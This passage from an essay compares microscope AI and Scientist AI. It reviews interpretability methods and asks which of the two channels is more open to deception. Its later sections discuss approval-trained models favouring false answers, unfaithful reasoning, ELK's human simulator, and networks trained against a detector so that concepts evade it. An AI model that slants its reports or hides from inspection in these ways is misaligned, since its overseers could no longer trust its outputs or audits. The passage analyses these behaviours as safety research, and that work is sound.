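| Scientist AI: the Explainer's statements | Verification | People would get the statements and could test some of them by experiment |
| Scientist AI: the scaffold | None for its code | People could read the code, but its harm estimates would come from the opaque Predictor |

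Microscope AI needs interpretability tools so that its users can read the network. Hubinger also wanted users to check beforehand, with interpretability tools, that the network performs no optimization. If the tools fail, people can still use the network as an oracle, but that is no longer microscope AI.

Scientist AI needs interpretability only for verification, and two tests can partly substitute for it. Researchers can score the Predictor's forecasts once the events have happened. About 80% of the statements it gave a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be true. They can also flip the truth value of a stated cause and see whether the answer changes. But neither test examines the inside of the network, so researchers still wouldn't know how the Predictor arrived at 0.8 for a cause that nobody can observe.

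### How much circuit tracing recovers

Circuit tracing can work very well on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku name the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut also led straight from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

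Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in these, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In about half of the rhyming poems they studied, they found features for a rhyme word that the model had planned before it wrote the line. In the other half, they found no such features, and it is hard to tell whether the model had not planned ahead or the method had missed them.

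These gaps arise partly because the researchers trace a substitute for the model. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduces this "replacement model", which the researchers train to approximate parts of the original with more readable components. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. Where it fails to reproduce the original's activations, the researchers make up the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. For each prompt, they also copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them.

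Olah, a co-author of the paper, had hoped to recover a network's own computation, but the replacement model is closer to the kind of explanation Rudin criticised, in which a second model imitates the first. It improves on the imitations she had in mind by approximating the original's internal activations as well as its answers. Researchers can also test what they find by intervening on the original, as they did with Texas and California. But some of the indirect effects they trace through the replacement may not exist in the original.

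The catalogue of features is incomplete too. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reported that its researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found roughly 3% of Sonnet's concepts at best.

### Many explanations of one network

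An explanation that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network can meet the usual standards of circuit research. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

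There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is. The two methods always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so one might expect to find out which one the network uses by examining its hidden neurons.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions:

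- **From circuit to algorithm.** They tested every part of the network to see whether it could compute XOR alone, and 85 circuits did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic operation. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations that were consistent with its activations, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.
- **From algorithm to circuit.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. A placement was perfect only if changing a step in the network always had the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

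The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the researchers enlarged the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations in the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve the problem either.

Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, although the improvement stopped at about four functions. This is a mild reason for hope, since large networks learn many tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that language models are very different from their toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why it would.

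Some of this ambiguity is harmless for microscope AI. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in where they place the same algorithm in the network, but someone who wants to learn about the subject rarely cares where the algorithm is. Both ways of building XOR are true descriptions of XOR. In an empirical subject, though, the explanations might imply different things about the world. If one explanation of a network trained on disease data attributes the disease to inflammation and another attributes it to diet, a biologist has two hypotheses that still need testing.

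Scientist AI faces a similar problem, because different causal models can fit the same data. Bengio and colleagues give a harmless example in the 2026 paper: in one model an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds, and in another the pounds determine the kilograms. But the Bayesian approach assigns every rival theory a probability. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior, and the only two candidate theories fit the data equally well. If one is two bits longer, it gets a probability of 20% and the shorter one gets 80%. A reader would see both theories with their probabilities, whereas in the XOR network thousands of explanations tied with perfect scores.

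### Finding something and ruling something out

A tool that gives insight into a quarter of prompts is much more useful for discovery than for verification. If a biologist tries it on 100 questions and gets 25 plausible patterns, she has 25 hypotheses to test and has lost only time on the other 75. Someone verifying a Predictor, however, usually wants to establish that something is absent, for example that no unstated factor drove the answer.

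Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unstated factor drove the answer, and that the tool reveals such a factor 25% of the time and never raises a false alarm (all numbers are invented). If the researcher finds nothing, the probability of such a factor falls only to 7.7% (0.075/0.975). If the tool revealed such a factor 95% of the time, the probability would fall to about 0.6% (0.005/0.905).

Lindsey and colleagues also see "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss an important safety-relevant computation, so a search that finds no problem should reassure people only a little. But the method has caught real problems. In one case, the traced computation showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate result that would lead to it, so its written reasoning was unfaithful.

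Having many valid explanations is also a bigger problem for verification. A biologist with two readings of a disease network can run an experiment to choose between them. But a doctor who asks whether the Predictor relied on "The reports share a source" is asking about the network itself. If one valid reading includes that step and another leaves it out, no drug trial will tell her which is right. Méloux and colleagues point out that one could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change the network's behaviour, but the doctor still wouldn't know whether the Predictor relied on that statement.

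### Amodei's timetable

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. He worried that it might come too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

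His optimism came mainly from recent work on circuits and from an exercise at Anthropic. One team deliberately introduced a fault into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This suggests that the tools can help with an audit, but it is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because the teams knew there was a fault to find.

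Amodei's goal is diagnosis, a kind of verification. Achieving it would help Scientist AI more directly than microscope AI, because a scan might reveal that a protein network relies on a flaw in its data without explaining how proteins fold. He also discusses scientific knowledge. He notes that AI has become better at predicting DNA and protein data but that the patterns it finds often give people no biological insight, and he thinks recent papers show that interpretability can help. However, his timetable is for detecting problems and includes no date for extracting science from networks.

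The target year for Anthropic's goal, 2027, is less than three months away as of October 2026. Lindsey and colleagues made their estimate of a quarter in March 2025, and they expected significantly different methods to follow. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, is one such method. It looks for concepts that a model can put into words, so it seems better suited to checking a Scientist AI's statements than to finding unspoken knowledge, where microscope AI would have the most to add. Researchers can now find individual mechanisms and some faults, but they are still far from being able to certify a whole network or read everything it has learned.

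### What Scientist AI needs instead

Better interpretability tools alone would not give Scientist AI good statements. Its designers first have to rewrite the training data, and they still lack an algorithm for doing so. The dataset needed to train a leading model is far too big to label by hand, so a program would have to separate the claims from the facts.

Some labelling errors would do much more damage than others. In the mathematics of the 2026 paper, the system treats every record as true. If the program correctly records that a journal reported a drug to be effective, the drug's effectiveness remains uncertain, with a probability of about 0.50 in the earlier example. If the program wrongly records "The drug works" as a factual observation, the posterior probability of that statement becomes 1, and no later trial can lower it. If it also records a contradictory statement as a fact, the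 data as a whole has a probability of zero, and the posterior is undefined because computing it requires dividing by zero.

If the program records a real measurement as somebody's claim, the error is usually less serious than the reverse, because the system loses some evidence but does not become certain of anything false. This supports Bengio and colleagues' policy of treating most sources as communication acts, even though the policy leaves the system with few direct facts to learn from.

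The Predictor must also approximate the posterior well. Bengio and colleagues want it to be "epistemically cautious", meaning it is rarely much more confident than the posterior justifies. With their tolerance ρ set to 0.1, the Predictor fails on a question when its answer is above 0.95 but the true posterior is below 0.90, or when its answer is below 0.05 but the posterior is above 0.10. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask after deployment, which is the hard part.

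Rare failures can still cause trouble in science because scientists select the most promising answers. Suppose a researcher asks about 10,000 possible drug targets and shortlists those the Predictor gives a probability above 0.95 (these numbers are also invented). If 20 targets deserve a probability that high and the Predictor wrongly gives it to another 10, it has failed on only one target in a thousand, but a third of the 30 targets on her shortlist should not be there. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some unusual questions. They compare this to established theories that fail when experiments reach untested conditions, which is also where a new hypothesis would be most valuable.

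Researchers could not measure these errors directly, because nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a realistic problem. They could compare the Predictor with exact answers on small problems and with the outcomes of real forecasts, but a Predictor that did well on both could still be wrong about an unobserved cause of a disease. Bengio and colleagues leave measuring this computational uncertainty to future work.

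The system's statements must also keep their meaning where direct evidence is scarce. Nobody can directly observe a person's intentions, for example, so a historian who asks whether a king wanted war depends almost entirely on what people wrote. If the evidence leaves the meaning of the historian's question unclear, the system is supposed to express uncertainty or give no answer. Scientist AI might therefore contribute little to history and parts of psychology, even if it works as designed.

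Bengio and colleagues propose tests of meaning that are easiest to score when people already know the answer, but in these fields they often don't. Interpretability could help. If the same internal features drove the answers to "The king wanted war" and "Historians believe the king wanted war", researchers would have reason to suspect that the Predictor had confused the two.

Scientist AI relies on a training process that never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues concede that the formal version of this requirement is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, but they believe engineers can build it into the training objective. Auditors could then read the objective and the training code instead of having to interpret the finished weights. This is a large part of how Scientist AI avoids relying on interpretability for its safety, though it makes that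 safety depend on the theory of how training works.

### If interpretability were solved

If reliable interpretability tools became available tomorrow, researchers could apply them to existing networks that predict weather or protein shapes. Microscope AI would then be close to working, at least where those networks had learned something general. Scientist AI would become much easier to audit, but its designers would still need to rewrite the training data, train a Predictor that approximates the posterior, and show that its statements mean what they appear to mean.

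Microscope AI depends much more on progress in interpretability than Scientist AI does, because people cannot get the knowledge out of the network without it. Scientist AI depends mainly on its data and training, and nobody has yet shown that these can work at the necessary scale. If they do, people could use many of its hypotheses without looking inside the network, as long as they can test them by experiment. For hypotheses they cannot test, they would want tools that can rule out hidden influences on the answer. Microscope AI does not have to meet that high a standard to make its first discoveries.

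## Turning networks into equations, programs and sentences

Several methods fall between the two proposals. They start with an opaque network, as microscope AI does, and end with an explicit statement, as Scientist AI does. The statement may be an equation, a program or an English sentence. Errors can enter when researchers fit the statement to the network, when they simplify it to make it readable, and when they give names to its parts.

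### Equations

Symbolic regression programs usually search for formulas in a way similar to natural selection. They combine variables and operations at random, keep the formulas that are short and accurate, and change them slightly to get new ones. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the search soon becomes impractical. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) applied symbolic regression directly to a simulation of six bodies attracting each other, and got a meaningless formula that fitted badly.

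They then used a network to split the problem into smaller parts. Their graph network treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a connection. It predicts how a body will accelerate in three steps:

1. For every pair of bodies, a small network computes a list of numbers called a message.
2. The messages to each body are added up.
3. A second small network turns the total into the body's acceleration.

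Forces in Newtonian physics add up in the same way, but nobody specifies that the network's messages should be forces. After training, the researchers record several thousand messages and search for a formula that fits them. Searching for each small network's formula separately is much easier than searching for both at once. If each search covers a billion formulas, two separate searches cover two billion, while a joint search covers a billion times a billion combinations.

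The program still has to decide how complicated the formula should be. In one simulation, the force between two bodies was inversely proportional to the distance r between them. The best formula with a complexity score of 14 had an average error of 2.48. At a score of 16 the error fell to 0.47, but at 22 it was still 0.38. The program picks the point where a little extra complexity reduces the error most in relative terms, which here gives the formula with a score of 16:

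(4.59m<sub>2</sub>Δy − 15.5m<sub>2</sub>Δx)/r²

Here m<sub>2</sub> is the other body's mass, and Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances to it. This is the correct law in a slightly different form, because the network had combined the horizontal and vertical parts of the force into one number. The program found the formula, but a person had to recognise that it described a force.

Whether symbolic regression could recover the law depended on the network's design. It failed in all eight simulations that the researchers compared when messages could contain 100 numbers and nothing encouraged the network to use fewer, but succeeded in all eight when messages were limited to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulated space. Both kinds of network predicted about equally well, so, as in the orbit experiments, it was impossible to tell from good predictions whether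 a network contained a readable law.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem whose answer they did not know. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to use the properties of each halo's neighbours to predict how much extra matter surrounds it. In a simulated universe with 215,854 halos, the formula they extracted from the network had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand.

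They then repeated the procedure without the 20% of halos that had the most extra matter, and got a formula of the same form. The network's average error was 0.063 on the halos it had trained on and 0.142 on the ones left out, while the formula's error rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. So the formula described dark matter better than the network did, even though it didn't match the network exactly, presumably because simplifying it had removed quirks that the network had picked up from its training data. This kind of mismatch is useful to people who want to learn about the subject, but it would be a problem for someone auditing the network.

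The formula is new, but it is far from a theory. It has seven fitted constants, and Cranmer and colleagues could explain only some of it, such as why nearby halos count for more. The test also used simulated halos, so it does not show that the formula works for the real universe.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to the real solar system. They took 33 years of NASA data on the positions of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons). They trained a graph network on the first 30 years and kept the last three for testing. In place of each body's mass, which was withheld, the network used a number that it learned during training. It divided the total force on the body by this number to get the body's acceleration.

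Symbolic regression tested more than 100 million formulas for the force between two bodies. The highest-scoring formula was Newton's law of gravitation.

The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. The error fell to 1.6% when the researchers re-estimated the masses using the formula instead of the part of the network that computed forces. With these masses, the formula predicted the three test years as well as Newton's law does with the true masses, whereas the network's predictions began to drift after several months. The estimates remained poor for bodies that barely affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons whose orbits would reveal their masses.

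This is a much better result than Vafa and colleagues got from their transformer, but Lemos and colleagues built two of Newton's laws of motion into their network. It divides force by mass to get acceleration, which is the second law, and it assumes the third, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They say the method needs prior knowledge of this kind. A suitable network would be much harder to design in a field where nobody knows the equivalent of the laws of motion. They also say that their way of trading accuracy against simplicity is only one of several, and they recommend treating the formulas as a shortlist for further experiments.

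### Programs

An equation is a poor way to describe a procedure with many steps, such as adding two long numbers. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, developed a method called MIPS that turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. Such a network keeps a "hidden state", which is a set of activations that carries information from one item of its input to the next. MIPS works as follows:

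1. It looks for the smallest network that can learn to do the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the network's weights while trying to preserve its accuracy.
3. It groups similar hidden states together, labels each group with whole numbers or bits, and makes a table of which state follows which.
4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table, and inserts them into a Python program.

For example, the researchers trained a network to add binary numbers, which contain only the digits 0 and 1. When they plotted 10,000 of its hidden states, the states fell into four tight groups. Four groups can represent two bits, and these turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The resulting program uses the ordinary school method of addition, in binary. It adds the two input digits and the carried digit, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is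 more than 1.

Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a tool for proving that software is correct, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers nobody had tested. A proof like this would be very difficult to produce for a network.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when the researchers gave it examples and asked for a program, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The researchers had excluded any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so in all 30 of MIPS's failures the network could do the task but MIPS could not convert the network into a program. One common cause was noise in the hidden states, which put a few wrong numbers in the table so that no simple formula fitted it. A person could sometimes guess the right rule from such a table. Another cause was that some networks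 did not use separate states. To find the most frequent number in a list, for instance, they seem to have used continuously varying quantities.

Simplifying a network's weights can make the program extracted from it readable, so that people can learn from it. In another task, a network had to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without simplification, MIPS produced a program that started with values such as 198 and 483 and repeatedly added and subtracted them in ways that are very hard to follow. With simplification, the program it produced from the same network just stored the last five numbers and added them up.

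Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) have since extended this work to transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a family of programming languages that can express what transformers compute. They rewrote the whole network as a RASP program, then used interventions to find a small part of the program that was enough to do the task. This often produced simple, readable programs when the network could also handle longer inputs than those it was trained on. The transformers were small and trained on artificial tasks, and nobody has converted a large language model this way.

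### Sentences from features

Most of what people want to know about medicine or society would not fit into a short formula or program. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a method by Movva and colleagues (2025) that produces hypotheses in English. Suppose a newspaper wants to know which headlines people click on (an invented example). The method has three steps:

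1. A sparse autoencoder turns a network's representation of each headline into a list of features.
2. A statistical model selects the few features that best predict clicks.
3. For each selected feature, a language model compares headlines that activate it strongly with headlines that do not activate it at all, and describes the difference in a sentence, such as "The headline asks a question."

*Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders have an advantage over other methods in this search for unknown concepts. The method is close to Olah's original idea of a telescope, since the network supplies the concepts but the knowledge about clicks comes from the newspaper's own data.

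Errors can enter at every step. Sparse autoencoders that start from different random weights often find different features, as *FaithfulSAE* (2025) points out, so the newspaper's list of candidates depends partly on chance. Selecting from that list can also produce false positives. If the newspaper tested 1,000 features unrelated to clicks, about 50 would still pass a significance test at the usual 5% level. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes combining this kind of search with formal statistical tests designed for large numbers of concepts.

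Finally, the language model may choose the wrong name. A feature that responds to the word "you" might get the description "The headline asks a question" because many of the headlines that activate it are questions. The newspaper could still test whether questions get more clicks, whatever the feature represents, by asking people to mark which of its new headlines are questions and comparing their clicks with those of the other headlines. Even if questions did get more clicks, the newspaper would still need an experiment to find out whether they cause people to click.

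### Sentences from activations

Other researchers train a language model to describe another model's activations directly. In LatentQA, the describing model receives a question about the activations, which replace some of the words in its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about the instructions the other model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others were about which words came before or after.

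They tested these "activation oracles" on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The researchers also trained models on facts about fictional people, such as their favourite foods, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for the facts. It answered correctly about 14% of the time with three openly available models and 35% of the time with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The open models themselves answered more than 80% of direct questions correctly, so reading their activations was much less effective than asking them.

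Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often give wrong answers and do not indicate when an answer is uncertain. The oracles also do not show how they reached an answer, because each one is itself an opaque network. Training them requires questions with known answers, which is a problem for microscope AI because nobody has such answers for undiscovered science.

A natural language autoencoder does not need known answers. It consists of two language models, a verbalizer that describes an activation in words and a reconstructor that tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).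 The verbalizer produced nonsense at first, so they gave it initial training on summaries written by Claude. The descriptions then accounted for 30–40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

The method has led to at least one discovery that the researchers could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

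Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. They gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and edited other details to match. They then rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to Claude's own activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house", which is evidence that the description was partly right. But the descriptions contain false details, such as the name of a king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The researchers therefore look for general themes and for claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

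A more basic problem is that training rewards any description that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation, whether or not the description is true. A description can be enough to identify an activation while revealing little about its content. Slava Chalnev independently developed a slightly different version of the method, which has the same problem. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this version's descriptions were good enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title.

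*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which researchers first trained a verbalizer on deliberately bad guesses, such as saying that a baking recipe was about dogs. After further training, the activations could be rebuilt from its descriptions almost as well as from an ordinary verbalizer's, but nearly all of its statements were still implausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

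Some critics also suspect that these methods mostly recover the text that the model has just read. If so, the describing model could answer questions from that text alone, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says makes activation oracles hard to evaluate. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that the methods recover more than the text. Three versions of a model, each with a different secret word, received the same text, and the verbalizer gave three different answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also recovered most of the secret words, by describing the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's. But its method did worse than the best existing ones at the harder task of detecting models that had learned broadly harmful behaviour.

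*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports perhaps the most encouraging result for microscope AI. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, about facts that a text only implies, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. They tried 32 ways of asking, and with almost all of them the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Its activations apparently contained knowledge that it did not use when it answered from the text. However, the researchers already knew the right answers, and without them it would have been hard to tell the correct descriptions from the invented ones.

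A sentence about a network's internals is therefore another explanation written by a model, and it needs the same checks as a sentence from Scientist AI. The autoencoder is stricter in one respect, because its reconstructor receives only the description, while Scientist AI's Predictor also receives the full context. But the autoencoder is less constrained to use words with their ordinary meanings, because its description of an activation only has to help rebuild that activation.

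### What people have learned

Biology is a promising field for these methods because networks can learn from more DNA and protein sequences than any person could read. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, reports in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model the Arc Institute trained on genomes. Biologists already knew the tree and can work it out by comparing DNA, so the result is a good check on the tools but not a discovery. A network might arrange species this way just by tracking how similar their sequences are. Goodfire hopes such models will eventually reveal unknown biological principles.

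The strength of the evidence varies a lot between the results so far:

| Result | Already known? | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Dark matter formula (Cranmer and colleagues) | No | Simulated halos left out of training |
| Law of gravitation (Lemos and colleagues) | Yes | Three more years of solar system data |
| Program for binary addition (Michaud and colleagues) | Yes | Mathematical proof |
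| Why Claude answered in Russian (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | No | Inspection of the training data |
| Species' places on the tree of life (Goodfire) | Yes | Comparison with the known tree |

None of these checks was a laboratory experiment. Of the two new results, one is about a simulated universe and the other about an AI model. The best evidence that the methods work comes from cases where people already knew the answer.

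The two proposals could work together. Researchers could extract a formula from a network and give it to a Scientist AI as one more hypothesis, which the system would assign a probability based on how well it explained the rest of the evidence. It would not matter much whether the formula matched the network exactly, as long as it described the world well. Scientist AI might not find such formulas easily on its own, because its search could miss good theories, and microscope AI has no built-in way to weigh a formula against its rivals.

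## Which channel is more open to deception

A message is deceptive if it was selected for its effect on the reader's beliefs rather than for its accuracy. A description of a network's activations that simply names the wrong king is a mistake, not deception. Selection for effect can happen while a system computes an answer, if it compares possible answers by what people would do after reading them, or during training, if training rewards answers that people find convincing.

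Suppose a system gives a doctor a 0.83 probability that a drug works when the evidence supports only 0.50. If the system never learned that medical reports often repeat each other, it has made an error. If it based the number on the drug's chemistry but cites three journal reports, its explanation is unfaithful, though the mismatch may have no purpose behind it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the one when adding seems to be an example. But if the system returns 0.83 because doctors rated confident answers higher during training, the answer is deceptive, even if the system contains no plan to deceive.

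Ordinary errors turn up on questions the doctor can check as well as on those she can't, so a few checks give her some idea of how far to trust the other answers. But selecting a system for her approval favours false answers mainly where she wouldn't notice them, so her checks would make the system look more reliable than it is.

### What training rewards

Today's chatbots show how this selection can arise. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), points out that these models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing their own goals. Later training rewards whatever human raters are likely to approve of. Because raters can fall for flattery or miss what a model has left out, text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than the truth.

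The two proposals would produce their messages differently:

| Message | Who or what produces it | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's answer | The model | Imitating people's writing, then pleasing raters |
| A Scientist AI's statement and its probability | The Explainer and the Predictor | Agreement with the posterior for a fixed dataset |
| A researcher's reading of a network | A person with interpretability tools | Accurate prediction of the data |
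| A second model's description of a network's activations | The second model | Known answers, or rebuilding the activations |

Neither proposal rewards a message for pleasing its reader, but that alone doesn't ensure an honest answer.

### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault, using many devices that people don't know how to operate. A network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a sequence that leads to a good one. But a video can look good because somebody has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the network must somehow represent the swap or the tampering. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is how to get the network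 to report what it represents about such events.

An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", an extra part that uses the network's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers would train it on easy cases in which people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- **The direct translator** converts what the network represents into human terms. If the network represents what is at every point in the building, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is on the pedestal.
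- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe.

In the easy cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, in which case the translator answers "No" and the simulator answers "Yes".

Mistakes by the people who label the training data make this problem worse. If they got, hypothetically, 20 of 10,000 answers wrong, the simulator could match all 10,000 labels while the translator would match only 9,980, so training would favour the simulator.

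A human simulator is a reporter that answers questions with what people would believe. It is not deceptive on its own, because it copies a belief and does not try to create one. The selection for deceptive plans comes from the AI's search through possible actions. If the search looks for a plan that people will approve, a plan that fools them will pass both checks, because the video will look right to them and the reporter will repeat their mistaken belief.

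Researchers have looked for training rules that favour the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the simulator answers "Yes" for both the real diamond and the fake. The counterexample is a reporter that would earn the reward without being any more honest, by varying its answers at random among the possibilities that fit the video.

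Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved more generally that no feedback-based training that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody has measured the sunshine, so the developers can't base their feedback on whether it was sunny. They can only reward answers that look right given what they observe.

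Friedl and colleagues add that their results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. (Ward is also an author of the 2026 Scientist AI paper.) The theorem rules out certainty but gives no probability of failure, so it does not refute the proposal. Bengio and his co-authors argue only that a human simulator is unlikely, since "X is true" has to explain many kinds of evidence besides what people say.

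The theorem does not rule out methods that look inside a system, but microscope AI has a version of the same problem. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to find where the network represents the diamond, using labels from people who watched the videos. The probe may find "the diamond is there" or "a person would think the diamond is there", and in the easy cases she couldn't tell which. A sparse autoencoder might find both features without labels, but she would still have to work out which was which. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* addresses this task of distinguishing a diamond that will stay in the vault from one that will only appear to stay there.

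### Why internals are harder to slant

The argument for reading internals is that training scores a microscope AI's network on how well its predictions match the data, not on how the network looks to the people who read it. The activations take whatever form improves those predictions. A researcher may still misread them, but nothing in training selects for activations that mislead her.

Byrnes's condition is stronger because it requires that the network not model the effects of its outputs at all. Hubinger replied that he wanted the same property.

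Whether a network has this property depends partly on its data. The data for predicting protein shapes from amino acid sequences contains nothing about biologists, but a network that predicts internet text will learn about AI researchers and their tools, so it could in principle represent what happens when somebody inspects it. Even then, training would never have rewarded it for using that knowledge on the people inspecting it. Byrnes noted that keeping a system ignorant of the world might make it safer, but nobody could learn from such a system what causes Alzheimer's disease.

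The argument fails if the network is already an agent with goals that its readers might obstruct. Byrnes half-joked about training a network in an underground bunker and cutting the power before digging up the computer to inspect it. He thought an ambitious misaligned system might still have left something manipulative for its inspectors. Hubinger's check for optimization would have to catch such a system early.

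### When readings influence training

The argument also fails if people's readings influence the network's training. Suppose biologists rate how sensible a network looks through an interpretability tool, and engineers then train the network to get higher ratings. The ratings may rise because the network now represents biology better, or because the activations that the tool displays have become more pleasing while the predictions depend on something else. The biologists can't tell which from the ratings. They now see a message that training has selected for its effect on them.

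Training a network against a tool that detects unwanted concepts carries the same risk. The penalty falls if a concept disappears, but also if the tool stops detecting a concept that is still there. In the second case, the tool's results look better even though the tool has become less informative about that network.

Not every attempt to make a network readable has this effect. Cranmer and colleagues limited the messages in their network to two or three numbers, and this restriction did not depend on what anyone thought of the result. But a researcher who trains 50 networks and publishes the one with the most convincing interpretation is herself selecting for what convinces. An experiment on the phenomenon being modeled would protect her readers better than examining the network again.

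When a second model writes the readings, its training also affects how open they are to deception. Natural language autoencoders can produce false descriptions, but their training does not reward them for deceiving anyone. If engineers trained the describing model on researchers' approval, its descriptions would be as open to deception as a chatbot's answers.

### How well people can detect deception

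Interpretability tools helped some of the teams in the Anthropic exercise that Amodei described, but methods that use only a model's text have also done well in audits for planted faults. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda, suspects that such audits overstate how well text-only methods work. Researchers put little pressure on their test models to sound harmless, whereas companies work hard to make their products seem friendly. A commercial model's text might therefore reveal much less, which would make its internals comparatively more informative.

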